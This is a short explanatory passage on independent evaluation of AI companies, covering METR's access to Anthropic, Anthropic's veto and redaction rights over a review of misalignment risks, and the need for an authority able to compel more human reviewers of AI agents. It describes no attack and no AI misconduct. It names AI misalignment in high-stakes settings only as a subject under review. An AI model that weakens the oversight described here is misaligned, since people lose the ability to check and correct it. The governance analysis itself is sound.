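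AI companies have begun to use outside evaluators, who can check a company's claims but don't set its staffing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

The terms of access still matter, because when a company can veto or redact a review, readers of the published version have to trust that the company would also have allowed a harsher one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their METR review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

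Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish could only report that a company has too few reviewers. Someone else would need the authority to make the company hire more reviewers or run fewer agents. US bank regulators can penalise a bank for inadequate monitoring, but U.S. Bank was not penalised until 2018, at least nine years after it began capping its alerts.
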